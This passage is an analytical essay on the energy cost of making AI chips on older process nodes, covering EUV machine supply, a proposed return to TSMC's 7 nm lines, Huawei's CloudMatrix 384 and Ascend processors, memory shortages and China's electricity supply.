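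Memory and connections make the energy penalty smaller for a complete system. *Exstill* (2026), which proposes a processor for running language models, cites evidence that the energy needed to move and store data falls more slowly than the energy needed for arithmetic, and that access to external memory over a conventional interface used the same energy on both nodes compared. When a chip runs Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta whose weights occupy 16 GB, about 2.8 of the 3.85 milliseconds needed for each token (a word or part of one) depend on the model's size. If most of that time is spent reading the weights from memory, a new process could do little to shorten it. Serving many users at once spreads each reading of the weights over more tokens, so arithmetic takes a larger share.

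If a share m of the newer system's energy goes to memory and other parts that stay the same, the system's energy penalty is m + (1 − m) × the logic's penalty. The table applies this formula to the low and high estimates, assuming m is 30 to 50%.

| Process, relative to 3 nm | Logic only | Whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 1.4–2 | 1.2–1.7 |
| 12–14 nm | 2.3–5 | 1.7–4 |

Energy penalties near 1.5 for 7 nm and between 2 and 3 for 12–14 nm seem most likely, because the high estimates rely on foundries' marketing. These values assume that the old chip has an equally good design, the same number formats and comparable memory, and that the operator can run it somewhat slower. Real machines such as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 also differ from their rivals in those respects and lose energy sending data between more chips, so their measured penalties can be higher.

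If an operator had enough spare electricity to expand its computing by 20% with its present chips, it could expand by only about 13% with chips that use 1.5 times as much energy for the same computing, and by about 7% with chips that use 3 times as much. A shortage of spare electricity would therefore reduce the benefit of extra chips, compared with leading-edge ones, by about a third at 7 nm and by half or more at 12–14 nm.

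## Could TSMC's 7 nm factories make AI chips again?

An energy penalty of around 1.5 is low enough to make TSMC's 7 nm production lines worth considering, since they already exist. In March 2026 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel suggested using them for AI chips in an interview with Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the supply of chips and data centres. Dylan Patel had just argued in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* that the supply of EUV machines, which a 7 nm fab can do without, would become the main limit on AI computing by 2028 or 2029.

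### How many EUV machines a gigawatt takes

The AI industry often measures computing in gigawatts, the power that the servers draw. Dylan Patel estimates that making 1 gigawatt of systems based on Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, takes about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 for memory. Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which comes to 1.1 million passes. The memory and 5 nm wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million.

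An EUV machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so in a year it completes

75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes

Making 1 gigawatt of Rubin systems a year therefore takes about three and a half machines. Together these cost around $1.2 billion, compared with around $50 billion for the finished data centre.

Chipmakers have 250 to 300 EUV machines. ASML can make about 70 a year now, and Dylan Patel expects it to make 80 next year and slightly over 100 a year by the end of the decade. That would give the world around 700 machines in 2030. If all of them were used to make AI chips, at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, they could support 200 gigawatts of new systems a year, compared with the 20 to 30 gigawatts Patel expects in 2026. Sam Altman's target of a gigawatt a week would use about a quarter of that 200-gigawatt capacity.

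The ceiling is approximate. Phones and computers will need some of the machines, which lowers it, but newer machines process more wafers per hour, which raises it. Dylan Patel left out this increase in speed for simplicity. His estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt also looks high. Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt data centre to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, or 400,000 per gigawatt. Each GPU has two large dies, and about 60 dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the GPUs would need only about 13,000 wafers if every die worked. Defective dies, central processors and networking chips add to the wafer count, but probably not enough to reach his figure. If the true count were half of his, the ceiling would be about 285 gigawatts.

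ASML could in principle build more EUV machines, but its suppliers would have to expand first. The main parts of each machine are the light source, the optics, and two stages that move the mask and the wafer. The stages accelerate in opposite directions at about nine times the acceleration due to gravity and have to stay aligned to within about a nanometre. Each machine needs about 18 mirrors, which the German company Zeiss makes from many extremely even layers of metal. Dylan Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand people at Zeiss do this work, and they take a long time to train. ASML's whole supply chain includes more than ten thousand companies, most of which don't expect anything like 200 gigawatts of demand and so haven't planned for it.

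### The proposal to go back to 7 nm

Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that companies had usually found ways around supposed hard limits on AI computing. When grid connections ran short, for example, data centres installed their own gas turbines. He asked whether companies could similarly turn to 7 nm chips if EUV machines ran short.

He started with Nvidia's 7 nm A100, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second (312 teraflops). He put the B100, a Blackwell chip, at a little over 1,000 teraflops, about three times as fast. Some of that gain came from better design, which engineers could repeat on the old process. He supposed that TSMC had about as much capacity at 7 nm as at 3 nm, perhaps 150,000 wafers a month. Even if an old wafer were worth half as much as a new one, the 7 nm lines might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

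The threefold gap is roughly right for a single die. Smith (2024), in *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, lists the B100 at 1,800 teraflops, but it has two dies, each about as large as the A100's. Rubin is a more relevant comparison for chips made later in the decade. It does 4,000 teraflops on two dies, so each die is more than six times as fast as an A100. A 7 nm wafer full of A100s therefore provides about a sixth as much 16-bit computing as a Rubin wafer.

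The lower figure of 50 gigawatts is plausible only if every die works and all of TSMC's other 7 nm customers give up their wafers. At 60 dies per wafer, 1.8 million wafers a year would then give 108 million A100s, more than five times as many chips as Epoch AI counts as shipped by the end of 2025. At 400 watts each, they would draw 43 gigawatts, and the rest of the servers would add more. Reaching 100 gigawatts would take a good deal more capacity than Dwarkesh Patel assumed.

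Gigawatts are also a misleading unit here because they measure the power that chips consume, and a less efficient chip consumes more power for the same computing.

### What is lost between chips

Dylan Patel replied that comparing peak 16-bit speeds makes the A100 look better than it is. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, but it designed the H100's Hopper generation mainly for 8-bit numbers and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. Nvidia's recent speed gains support him. According to SemiAnalysis, 16-bit speed rises about 1.6-fold from the GB200, the fastest version of Blackwell at its launch, to Rubin, while 4-bit and 8-bit speeds rise about 3.5-fold.

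His main objection concerned communication between chips. Large language models run on many chips at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek, for example, split one of its models across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens or hundreds of terabytes per second within a chip, about 1 terabyte per second between chips in the same rack, and about 0.1 terabytes per second between racks. Moving data between chips or racks also takes time and energy.

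Data has to cross these boundaries more often when a model runs on 7 nm chips, because each die holds less. The A100 has 54 billion transistors, and Rubin has 336 billion, according to CUDO Compute's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*. Matching Rubin's transistor count would take about six A100s, so some of the data that stays inside a Rubin package would have to travel between separate chips. Manufacturers can join several 7 nm dies in one package, as Huawei does, but they can do the same with 3 nm dies.

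As evidence, Dylan Patel said that Blackwell runs DeepSeek's models and Kimi K2.5, another large Chinese model, about 20 times as fast as Hopper when each user receives 100 tokens a second. Blackwell does arithmetic only two or three times as fast as Hopper.

### Where the 20-fold gap comes from

Smaller transistors can't explain this gap, because Nvidia makes both Hopper and Blackwell on versions of a 4 nm-class process. Smith concluded that virtually all of Blackwell's efficiency gains had to come from its architecture. Dylan Patel himself said that the two were on the same node and that engineers could bring some of the improvements back to 7 nm. He thought others would be impossible on a 7 nm chip, but he didn't say which. So although his example is good evidence that networking matters, it gives little reason to rule out making AI chips at 7 nm.

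His firm's benchmarks help show what causes the gap. *InferenceX v2* (Dylan Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) measured how many tokens each GPU produces at different response speeds. The speed matters because an operator can serve more users at once if each is willing to wait longer. At 75 tokens per second per user, the GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Blackwell GPUs, produced up to 55 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100. According to SemiWiki's summary, a newer version of the rack produced between 9.7 and 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on the response speed. The figure of 20 is within the range of results, but it doesn't hold at every response speed.

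Part of the explanation is that an H100 server has only eight closely linked GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, or 640 GB in total. DeepSeek's model has about 670 billion parameters, which take up about 670 GB in 8-bit form. The model is only slightly too big for one server, but much of its traffic then has to use the slow network between servers, which can greatly reduce speed. The GB200 rack has 13.4 terabytes of GPU memory, according to Nvidia, and fast links between all 72 GPUs.

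Dylan Patel and colleagues also compared the rack with ordinary eight-GPU servers of the same Blackwell generation. At 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in the rack produced almost three times as many tokens as one in a server. At 130 tokens per second per user, the advantage nearly vanished, because the operator was serving so few users at once that eight GPUs could handle the work. For Kimi K2.5, SemiAnalysis reports that the rack's links raised peak output about threefold, from 4,021 to 12,587 tokens per second per GPU.

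Memory can matter about as much. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* compares two Blackwell racks with similar silicon, one with 50% more HBM per GPU. On a DeepSeek model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the extra memory allowed a better division of the work and raised output per GPU by up to 2.83 times.

Designers could put much of this into a 7 nm system. Linking 72 chips instead of eight depends largely on switches and cables, and a 7 nm die can use short number formats and modern HBM. Matching the speed of the newest links may be harder. Blackwell has as many links as Hopper, but each link is twice as fast, and each lane is four times as fast as the A100's. Circuits that fast may work less well at 7 nm. However, Rubin puts its connections on separate small dies, and a 7 nm processor could perhaps do the same with dies made on a newer process.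 A 7 nm chip would still have fewer transistors, so the system would need more chips for each model and would be best suited to work that involves little communication.

Training can be work of this kind. Dylan Patel and Nishball (2025), in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, found that training Meta's Llama 3 70B with 8-bit arithmetic took about 10% more energy per token on some 2,000 H100s than on 64. With 16-bit arithmetic, efficiency fell by 1 or 2%. The test was fairly easy, because the larger runs added copies of the model rather than splitting each copy into smaller pieces. Still, it shows that training can use many more chips, spread over many racks, without using much more energy per token.

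Software is another obstacle for a new 7 nm chip. In the same study, better software alone raised the speed of 16-bit training on 128 H100s by 57% during 2024. A new design would start without this tuning, and the lost performance could easily outweigh the extra energy used by the old process.

### Operations per watt

The table shows how much computing each of four Nvidia chips does per watt at peak speed, without sparsity. The speeds come from Nvidia's data sheet for the A100, Smith for the H100 and B200, and Nvidia's specifications for Rubin. Rubin's power rating comes from CUDO Compute. The A100 has no 8-bit floating-point format, so its 8-bit figure is for whole numbers.

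| | A100 | H100 | B200 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process | 7 nm | 4 nm-class | 4 nm-class | 3 nm |
| Rated power (W) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 16-bit speed (teraflops) | 312 | 990 | 2,250 | 4,000 |
| 16-bit teraflops per watt | 0.78 | 1.41 | 2.25 | 1.74 |
| 8-bit trillion operations/s per watt | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 7.6 |

In 16-bit arithmetic, the A100 uses 2.2 times as much energy per operation as Rubin and 2.9 times as much as the B200. Rubin is less efficient than the B200 at 16 bits because Nvidia used so much of the chip for shorter formats. In 8-bit arithmetic, the A100 uses 4.9 times as much energy per operation as Rubin. The ratio rises to almost 20 if the A100's 16-bit speed is compared with Rubin's 4-bit speed of 35,000 teraflops, but most of that difference comes from the change of format.

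Rated power is only a rough guide to energy use. Nvidia sells a version of the A100 with a 250-watt limit and the same rated peak speed, which would reduce the 16-bit penalty relative to Rubin from 2.2 to 1.4. But that card probably can't sustain its peak speed for long.

The B200 does 1.6 times as much work per watt as the H100 on nearly the same transistors (see their columns in the table), so better design can improve efficiency a lot without a new process. From the A100 to the B200, work per watt rose 2.9-fold. *Defying Moore* attributes a factor of about 1.4 to the move from 7 nm to 5 nm, which leaves a factor of about 2 for everything else. A good new design at 7 nm might therefore use about 1.4 times as much energy per operation as the B200. Restarting production of the A100 would be a much worse choice, because it uses 2.9 times as much.

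At the scale Dwarkesh Patel had in mind, 50 to 100 gigawatts of A100s would do as much 16-bit computing as 22 to 45 gigawatts of Rubin chips, but only as much 8-bit computing as 10 to 20 gigawatts of them. If a new 7 nm design used 1.5 times as much energy as Rubin for the same work, the same 50 to 100 gigawatts would match 33 to 67 gigawatts of Rubin, as long as communication between the extra chips didn't waste too much power.

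### Whether the electricity would be there

Dylan Patel said chipmakers might return to 7 nm if computing became valuable enough to justify the higher cost and power use. Some AI companies already pay a premium to rent older hardware. He estimates that an H100 costs $1.40 an hour to own and run over five years, and he has seen companies agree to pay as much as $2.40 an hour for two or three more years of use. If new chips were plentiful, he would expect the H100's rental price to fall towards $1 and then $0.70 as Blackwell and Rubin arrived in volume.

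If power prices doubled, the hourly cost of an H100 would rise only from $1.40 to about $1.50. Buyers could therefore accept a chip that used twice as much energy, if they could get enough electricity.

Dylan Patel thinks they could, at least in the United States. American utilities keep a large reserve for the few hours a year when demand peaks. He estimates that data centres could use about 20% of the grid's capacity, or 200 gigawatts, if batteries and backup plants covered those hours. He also counts 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment, including ship engines and converted aircraft engines, and expects on-site generation to supply hundreds of gigawatts in total. Some of these sources cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as an efficient gas plant, but he thinks AI companies can afford them. He admits that regulation makes the grid proposal difficult and that electricians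 are scarce. One 1.2-gigawatt site in Texas has needed about 5,000 workers.

His two forecasts fit together less well than he suggests. The 200 gigawatts of spare grid capacity is a single total, whereas the 200-gigawatt ceiling on chips is per year. More than 70% of AI data centres are in America. If that share held, chip production at the ceiling would add about 140 gigawatts of computing there each year, which would need 170 to 180 gigawatts of power after cooling and transmission losses. The spare grid capacity would last little more than a year, and on-site generation perhaps a few years more. Electricity could then become the limit even without 7 nm chips.

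In those conditions, 7 nm chips would be a poor use of power. Adding 50 to 100 gigawatts of them to 200 gigawatts of Rubin would raise electricity demand by 25 to 50%, but total computing by only 17 to 33% with a good new design and 5 to 22% with A100s. The proposal makes more sense if chip production stays far below the ceiling while power supply grows as quickly as Dylan Patel expects.

### Old logic factories don't make memory

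A 7 nm line produces only logic dies, so it would not relieve the shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Dylan Patel estimates that memory takes about 30% of the large technology companies' capital spending in 2026. Memory producers cut back in 2023 and 2024, and he expects little new capacity before late 2027 or 2028.

Making A100s would worsen this shortage because they need 3.6 times as much HBM as Rubin for the same 16-bit computing. An A100 has 80 GB for 312 teraflops, while Rubin has 288 GB for 4,000. The 108 million A100s in the earlier calculation would use as much HBM as 75 gigawatts of Rubin systems but do only as much 16-bit computing as 21 gigawatts of them. A new 7 nm design could have less memory per chip, but the operator would then have to split each model across even more chips.

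Memory also limits how far 7 nm logic can relieve a shortage of EUV machines. Of the 2 million EUV passes needed for a gigawatt of Rubin, 1.1 million are for 3 nm logic. The rest are for 5 nm wafers and memory, and there are so few 5 nm wafers that at least 0.75 million passes must be for memory. Even if the logic needed no EUV, a gigawatt with the same memory would still occupy about 1.3 machines.

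Dwarkesh Patel asked whether AI chips could use ordinary memory, which takes fewer wafers than HBM. Dylan Patel objected that ordinary memory is far too slow. A stack of the newest HBM delivers about 2.5 terabytes per second through 13 mm of the chip's edge, while ordinary memory delivers at most about 0.13 terabytes per second through the same length. A fast chip would spend most of its time waiting for data. He also doubted that customers would accept slower answers for a lower price, even for tasks that run for hours.

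The objection about bandwidth is weaker for a 7 nm chip, which does fewer operations per second and so needs less bandwidth. If ordinary memory replaced the five HBM stacks on an A100, the chip would get roughly 0.64 terabytes per second, based on the more favorable of Dylan Patel's figures. That is a third of its present bandwidth, but about the same as Rubin's per 8-bit operation. Such a chip might suit slow, cheap background work. It would still need memory from the same few producers, but that memory would take less wafer area per gigabyte than HBM.

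Converting old logic fabs to memory production is possible but slow, because logic and memory need different mixes of equipment. Micron, one of the three main memory producers, has bought a Taiwanese fab that made older kinds of chips, but mainly to get a finished building for its machines. According to CNAS, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from its older H200 to its newer Rubin in March 2026, when uncertainty over regulation held up H200 sales to China. A new 7 nm chip with HBM would have to compete with Rubin for memory and packaging.

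## Huawei's CloudMatrix 384: many less efficient chips in a country with ample electricity

Huawei already sells a large AI computer built from 7 nm chips. American export controls bar the company from TSMC's advanced processes, and China's own factories can't buy EUV machines. In a 2025 speech, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, said the company would meet demand by using the process nodes "practically available to the Chinese mainland" and joining many processors into machines it calls SuperPoDs. The best known of these, the CloudMatrix 384, is the closest so far to a real test of whether a country can make up for inefficient chips by using more electricity.

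*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the machine, which has 384 Ascend 910C processors. Each is a package of two identical logic dies and eight stacks of memory. Twelve racks hold the Ascend processors and 192 ordinary central processors, and four more racks hold only network switches.

Eight Ascends share a node with seven switch chips, each of which has 16 links to a second tier of 112 switch chips in the four network racks. The 48 nodes have 5,376 of these links, and the second tier has the same number of ports, so all the processors can send data at full speed at the same time. Bandwidth falls by less than 3% when data leaves a node, which lets software treat the 16 racks almost as one computer.

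Copper cables can't carry signals this fast over such distances, so Huawei sends the data between racks as light. That takes 6,912 optical transceivers (18 per processor), which convert electrical signals to light and back. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) write in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that Nvidia announced a similar machine with 256 H100s in 2022 but dropped it because the transceivers and the second tier of switches made it expensive and unreliable and used a lot of power. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 instead puts 72 stronger processors in a single rack and links them with copper.

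### Energy per operation compared with Nvidia's rack

SemiAnalysis's most widely quoted estimates give the CloudMatrix 300 petaflops of 16-bit computing for 559 kilowatts, and the NVL72 180 petaflops for 145 kilowatts (a petaflop here is a thousand teraflops). Dividing power by speed gives the energy per operation:

CloudMatrix 384: 559,000 W / (300 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 1.86 pJ

GB200 NVL72: 145,000 W / (180 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) = 0.81 pJ

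The ratio is 2.3. Patel and colleagues give 2.5 in the text of their article, because they put the CloudMatrix's power at 4.1 times the NVL72's rather than 3.9. Their subtitle gives 2.6, slightly more than their own figures support. The difference is too small to matter much, since all of these figures are based on estimates of the machines' power draw at full load.

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
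|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| 16-bit speed (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Energy per 16-bit operation (pJ) | 1.86 | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| High-bandwidth memory (TB) | 49 | 13.4 | 3.7 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,230 | 576 | 2.1 |

The penalty depends on the task. The CloudMatrix has 2.1 times the memory bandwidth for 3.9 times the power, so the penalty would be about 1.8 when memory bandwidth limits speed, as it often does while a language model writes its answer. Blackwell can also calculate with 4-bit numbers, at twice its 8-bit speed, while the Ascend 910C can't go below 8 bits. For a model that runs well in 4-bit form, the penalty would rise towards 5.

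Huawei's engineers also measured the machine running DeepSeek-R1, and each Ascend generated 1,943 tokens per second. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* cites an average of 1,850 for each Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, in DeepSeek's own service. The CloudMatrix draws about 1,460 watts per processor, counting everything in the racks, or 0.75 joules per token. An eight-GPU Hopper server draws about 10 kilowatts at most, or about 0.69 joules per token.

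By this measure the machine is nearly as efficient as Nvidia's previous generation. But I expect the true gap to be somewhat wider, because Huawei's figure comes from a tuned test, while DeepSeek's is an average from a live service with varying load.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese chips needed 30 to 50% more electricity than Nvidia's H20 to generate the same number of tokens. The H20 is a cut-down Hopper chip with slow arithmetic and fast memory, which makes it unusually efficient at generating tokens.

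### How much of the gap comes from the process

*Defying Moore* estimates that the step from 7 nm to 5 nm saves about 30% of the energy used by logic. If Blackwell's process would save as much, and logic accounts for 60 to 75% of the CloudMatrix's energy, the same design on Nvidia's process would use about 1.5 picojoules per operation instead of 1.86. That is still 1.8 or 1.9 times as much as the NVL72 uses.

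The CloudMatrix's transceivers account for only a small share of its power use, despite their number. Huawei (2026) says that its newest system saves over 550 kilowatts by eliminating 48,000 transceivers of 800 gigabits per second, or about 11.5 watts each. The CloudMatrix's transceivers are half as fast. If they also use half the power, all 6,912 would draw about 40 kilowatts, or 7% of the system's total.

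Older memory explains even less. Reading HBM of this generation takes roughly 4 picojoules per bit, so the CloudMatrix 384 would use about 39 kilowatts for memory at full bandwidth. At the same energy per bit, the NVL72 would use about 18 kilowatts, which is nearly as much per unit of computing capacity.

After these corrections, the CloudMatrix would still use about 1.7 times as much energy per operation as the NVL72. Much of this difference presumably comes from the design of the Ascend processor. Some comes from the supporting parts, which a machine with weaker processors needs more of. The CloudMatrix has 448 switch chips in its main network and 192 central processors, while the NVL72 has 18 larger switch chips and 36 central processors.

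The estimate is rough, but it is close to the twofold gain that Nvidia got between the A100 and the B200 from changes other than the manufacturing process. Huawei's energy disadvantage therefore looks more like a few years' lag in design than a limit set by the 7 nm process, and its engineers could in principle make up much of it without a better factory.

### Dies from Taiwan

The CloudMatrix is weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing. Huawei designed the Ascend 910C, but Patel and colleagues report that TSMC made the vast majority of its dies. Every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained contained TSMC silicon. Huawei got around the sanctions by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers through another company, Sophgo. The wafers yielded 2.9 million dies, enough for 800,000 of the single-die 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C.

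The memory was also foreign. Huawei stockpiled 13 million stacks of HBM, mostly from Samsung, before the United States restricted exports in December 2024. That would be enough for 1.6 million processors. More arrived later through a Taiwanese design company, which had Samsung's memory packaged with a cheap 16 nm die. This made it legal to ship, and buyers in China could then remove the memory by melting the solder.

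So the machine shows what a designer can do with good 7 nm dies and plenty of foreign memory. To build the same machine from Chinese parts, Huawei depends on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, and on memory makers that have only begun to produce HBM.

SMIC makes its most advanced chips by DUV multi-patterning. According to a 2026 Epoch AI report on Huawei, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3P. Some people call N+3 a 5 nm-class process and others a 7 nm-class one. The next version, N+4, should be about 20% denser. Density is a poor measure of energy efficiency. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a phone chip made on N+3, which found higher density but still a significant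 efficiency gap to foreign rivals.

SMIC doesn't publish its yields. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that close to 40% of Huawei's AI chips worked, up from about 20% a year earlier. Huawei seems to have designed its next chip with smaller dies to raise the yield, since a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. The 910C has two dies of about 665 mm² each, while the Ascend 950, which relies much more on SMIC, has two of about 400 mm².

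The smaller dies make Huawei's 2026 flagship, the 950, much slower than its 2025 predecessor, the 910C, by Epoch AI's measure. The 910C does about 0.8 times as much computing as an H100, and the 950 about 0.5 times. However, the 950 adds 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats that the 910C lacks.

### Why memory limits production

SMIC's logic capacity is probably not limiting Huawei at the moment. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have advanced capacity of nearly 50,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025. A wafer has room for about 140 dies of 400 mm². Even if only a third of them worked, the roughly one million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would need less than a tenth of SMIC's advanced capacity. That leaves a wide margin, even though phone chips and other Chinese AI companies also need wafers.

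HBM is much scarcer. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and breaks the total down by where the memory comes from:

| Processor | Memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, not HBM | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM from the stockpile and smuggling | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

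Only 240,000 of the processors use Chinese HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, a stage that needs a lot of arithmetic for each byte of memory traffic and so works with slower memory. Huawei reserves the HBM for the 950DT, which generates the answers.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling estimates are speculative, because they rest on unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors. The total is more reliable, since it matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship. It is equivalent to 880,000 H100s in computing power, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's 2026 output.

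The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out this year. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output would be around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. As China's memory production grows, the weakness of Huawei's individual chips will matter more. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold.

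### Newer systems and their power use

Huawei launched the Atlas 960E SuperPoD in September 2026. It can hold 4,096 processors and do 8 million teraflops of 8-bit arithmetic, or about 2,000 per processor, twice as many as the Ascend 950. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, explains that the machine turns electrical signals into light within a few centimetres of the processor, which reduces the power lost in wiring. Huawei's saving of 550 kilowatts is about as much as an entire CloudMatrix uses. It amounts to 134 watts per processor, or 9% of what the CloudMatrix draws per processor.

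The saving is relative to a hypothetical machine with ordinary transceivers, and Huawei's announcement doesn't give the total power of the Atlas 960E. So the 2025 comparison with the NVL72 is still the most useful one for a complete system. Nvidia claims that its newer Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, but much of that gain comes from short number formats.

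Larger SuperPoDs also share their network less evenly. Huawei's planned 8,192-processor system connects 64 processors in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods through another layer of switches. Distant processors must compete for the same links, unlike in the CloudMatrix. Epoch AI thinks this design could work well for models that split into many small "experts", which exchange many tiny messages, but found too little evidence from real use to judge.

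### Tau scaling

Huawei's longer-term answer to its lack of EUV is what it calls the Tau (τ) Scaling Law, where tau is the time a signal takes to travel through a circuit. In May 2026 Huawei (2026) proposed "replacing geometric scaling with time (τ) scaling", which means shortening delays at every level, from the transistor to the data centre, instead of only shrinking transistors. It expects its best chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031.

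The main technique, LogicFolding, splits a circuit between two layers of silicon bonded face to face, so that a signal can cross to the other layer instead of travelling along a wire hundreds of micrometres long. Tingbo He, who leads Huawei's chip work, describes the first results in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (2026). The Kirin 2026, a phone chip, has 50 million connections between its layers, of which 10 to 15% carry signals. At the same performance as its single-layer predecessor, it used 66% less power in the block that runs neural networks, 58% less in the graphics block and 41% less in the main processor core.

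Most of the power saving in the neural-network block came from lowering its voltage from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Because power varies with the square of voltage, that drop alone would cut power to 42% of the old level. The measured level is 34%, so shorter wires and other changes account for a further reduction of about a fifth. Folding made room for four large cores in place of one large and two small ones. The new cores did the same work at a 63% lower clock speed, which allowed the lower voltage.

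Much of the gain thus comes from using more silicon and running it slowly, but an operator short of chips would rather run them fast. At full speed and 0.7 volts, the block does 2.4 times as much work as its predecessor, and the lower voltage saves only about a third of the energy per operation. He acknowledges this choice, calling tau "a time scaling law, not an energy law". But as long as HBM is the scarcest part, Huawei might have logic to spare for slower, wider chips.

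The measurements compare Huawei's chip only with its own predecessor. He also states that moving data takes more than 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, which would make shorter connections valuable there. But a phone chip that draws perhaps 10 watts is much easier to cool and to make than an AI processor that draws hundreds. Epoch AI expects no folded Ascend before 2030, and expects a folded chip with the density of a 1.4 nm process to remain less efficient than a flat chip made on that process. Hutcheson (2026), in *Huawei's Strategic Assault on Moore's Law*, is more dismissive and sees "little new here". Stacking is an old idea, but the savings measured on the phone chip are large.

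### China's electricity supply

Patel and colleagues argue that China is short of silicon, not power, and note that since 2011 it has added as much generating capacity as the whole American grid has. Official statistics support them. China used about 9,850 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, more than twice as much as the United States, and about 600 terawatt-hours more than it had used the year before. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that the world's data centres used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024. About a quarter of that was in China, where it made up roughly 1% of the country's electricity use. The agency expects Chinese data centres' annual use to grow by 175 terawatt-hours by 2030, less than a third of the growth in China's total consumption in 2024.

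China's spare capacity is harder to measure. At the end of 2024 the country had about 3,350 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with a peak demand of about 1,450 gigawatts. About 1,400 gigawatts of that capacity was wind and solar, which may produce little when demand peaks. The rest exceeded peak demand by about a third, but some of it was hydropower, which depends on rainfall.

Huawei's machines draw little power on this scale. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that the company has deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C. If these were all full CloudMatrix 384s, 1,000 would draw 0.56 gigawatts. If all 1.5 million processors made in 2026 drew as much as those in a CloudMatrix, they would need 2.2 gigawatts, or about 19 terawatt-hours a year, which is 0.2% of China's electricity consumption.

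Even in a very optimistic forecast, a year's production of Huawei chips would use a small share of China's electricity. Epoch AI calculates that if China's memory industry grew much faster than expected, Huawei might produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. At the CloudMatrix's efficiency, the equivalent of 18 million H100s would require 33 gigawatts, or about 290 terawatt-hours over a year, which is 3% of China's 2024 consumption. Other Chinese companies' chips and several years of production would add to this, but by then the chips should also be more efficient.

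### Power discounts and local limits

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia had increased subsidies that cut power bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips. Data centres with Nvidia's chips didn't qualify. The provinces acted after technology companies complained that domestic chips from Huawei and others cost more to run. With the subsidy, the price of electricity could fall to about 0.4 yuan (5.6 American cents) per kilowatt-hour.

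Halving the price of electricity offsets the cost of using twice as much for the same computing. It more than offsets the 30 to 50% of extra electricity that the newspaper reported relative to the H20, and it nearly offsets the CloudMatrix's use of 2.3 times as much electricity per unit of computing as the NVL72. But the savings are modest compared with the price of the hardware. At 5.6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a processor that draws 1,460 watts costs about $700 a year to power, so the discount saves at most another $700 a year. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs around $20,000. The subsidy makes domestic chips easier to accept, but it doesn't increase their supply, and the provinces pay for the wasted energy.

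Electricity can still limit computing in particular places. The best wind and solar sites are in the north and west, while most users are near the coast, so the government has encouraged companies to build data centres inland. Under a national plan from 2024, new data centres in the designated hubs were also to get more than 80% of their electricity from green sources by the end of 2025. All three provinces with discounts contain such hubs. A data centre whose chips use 2.3 times as much energy for the same computing needs 2.3 times as much clean power, along with larger grid connections and more cooling. Inefficient chips are therefore a burden for local planners, even if they add little to national electricity demand.

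### Scarce chips and idle data centres

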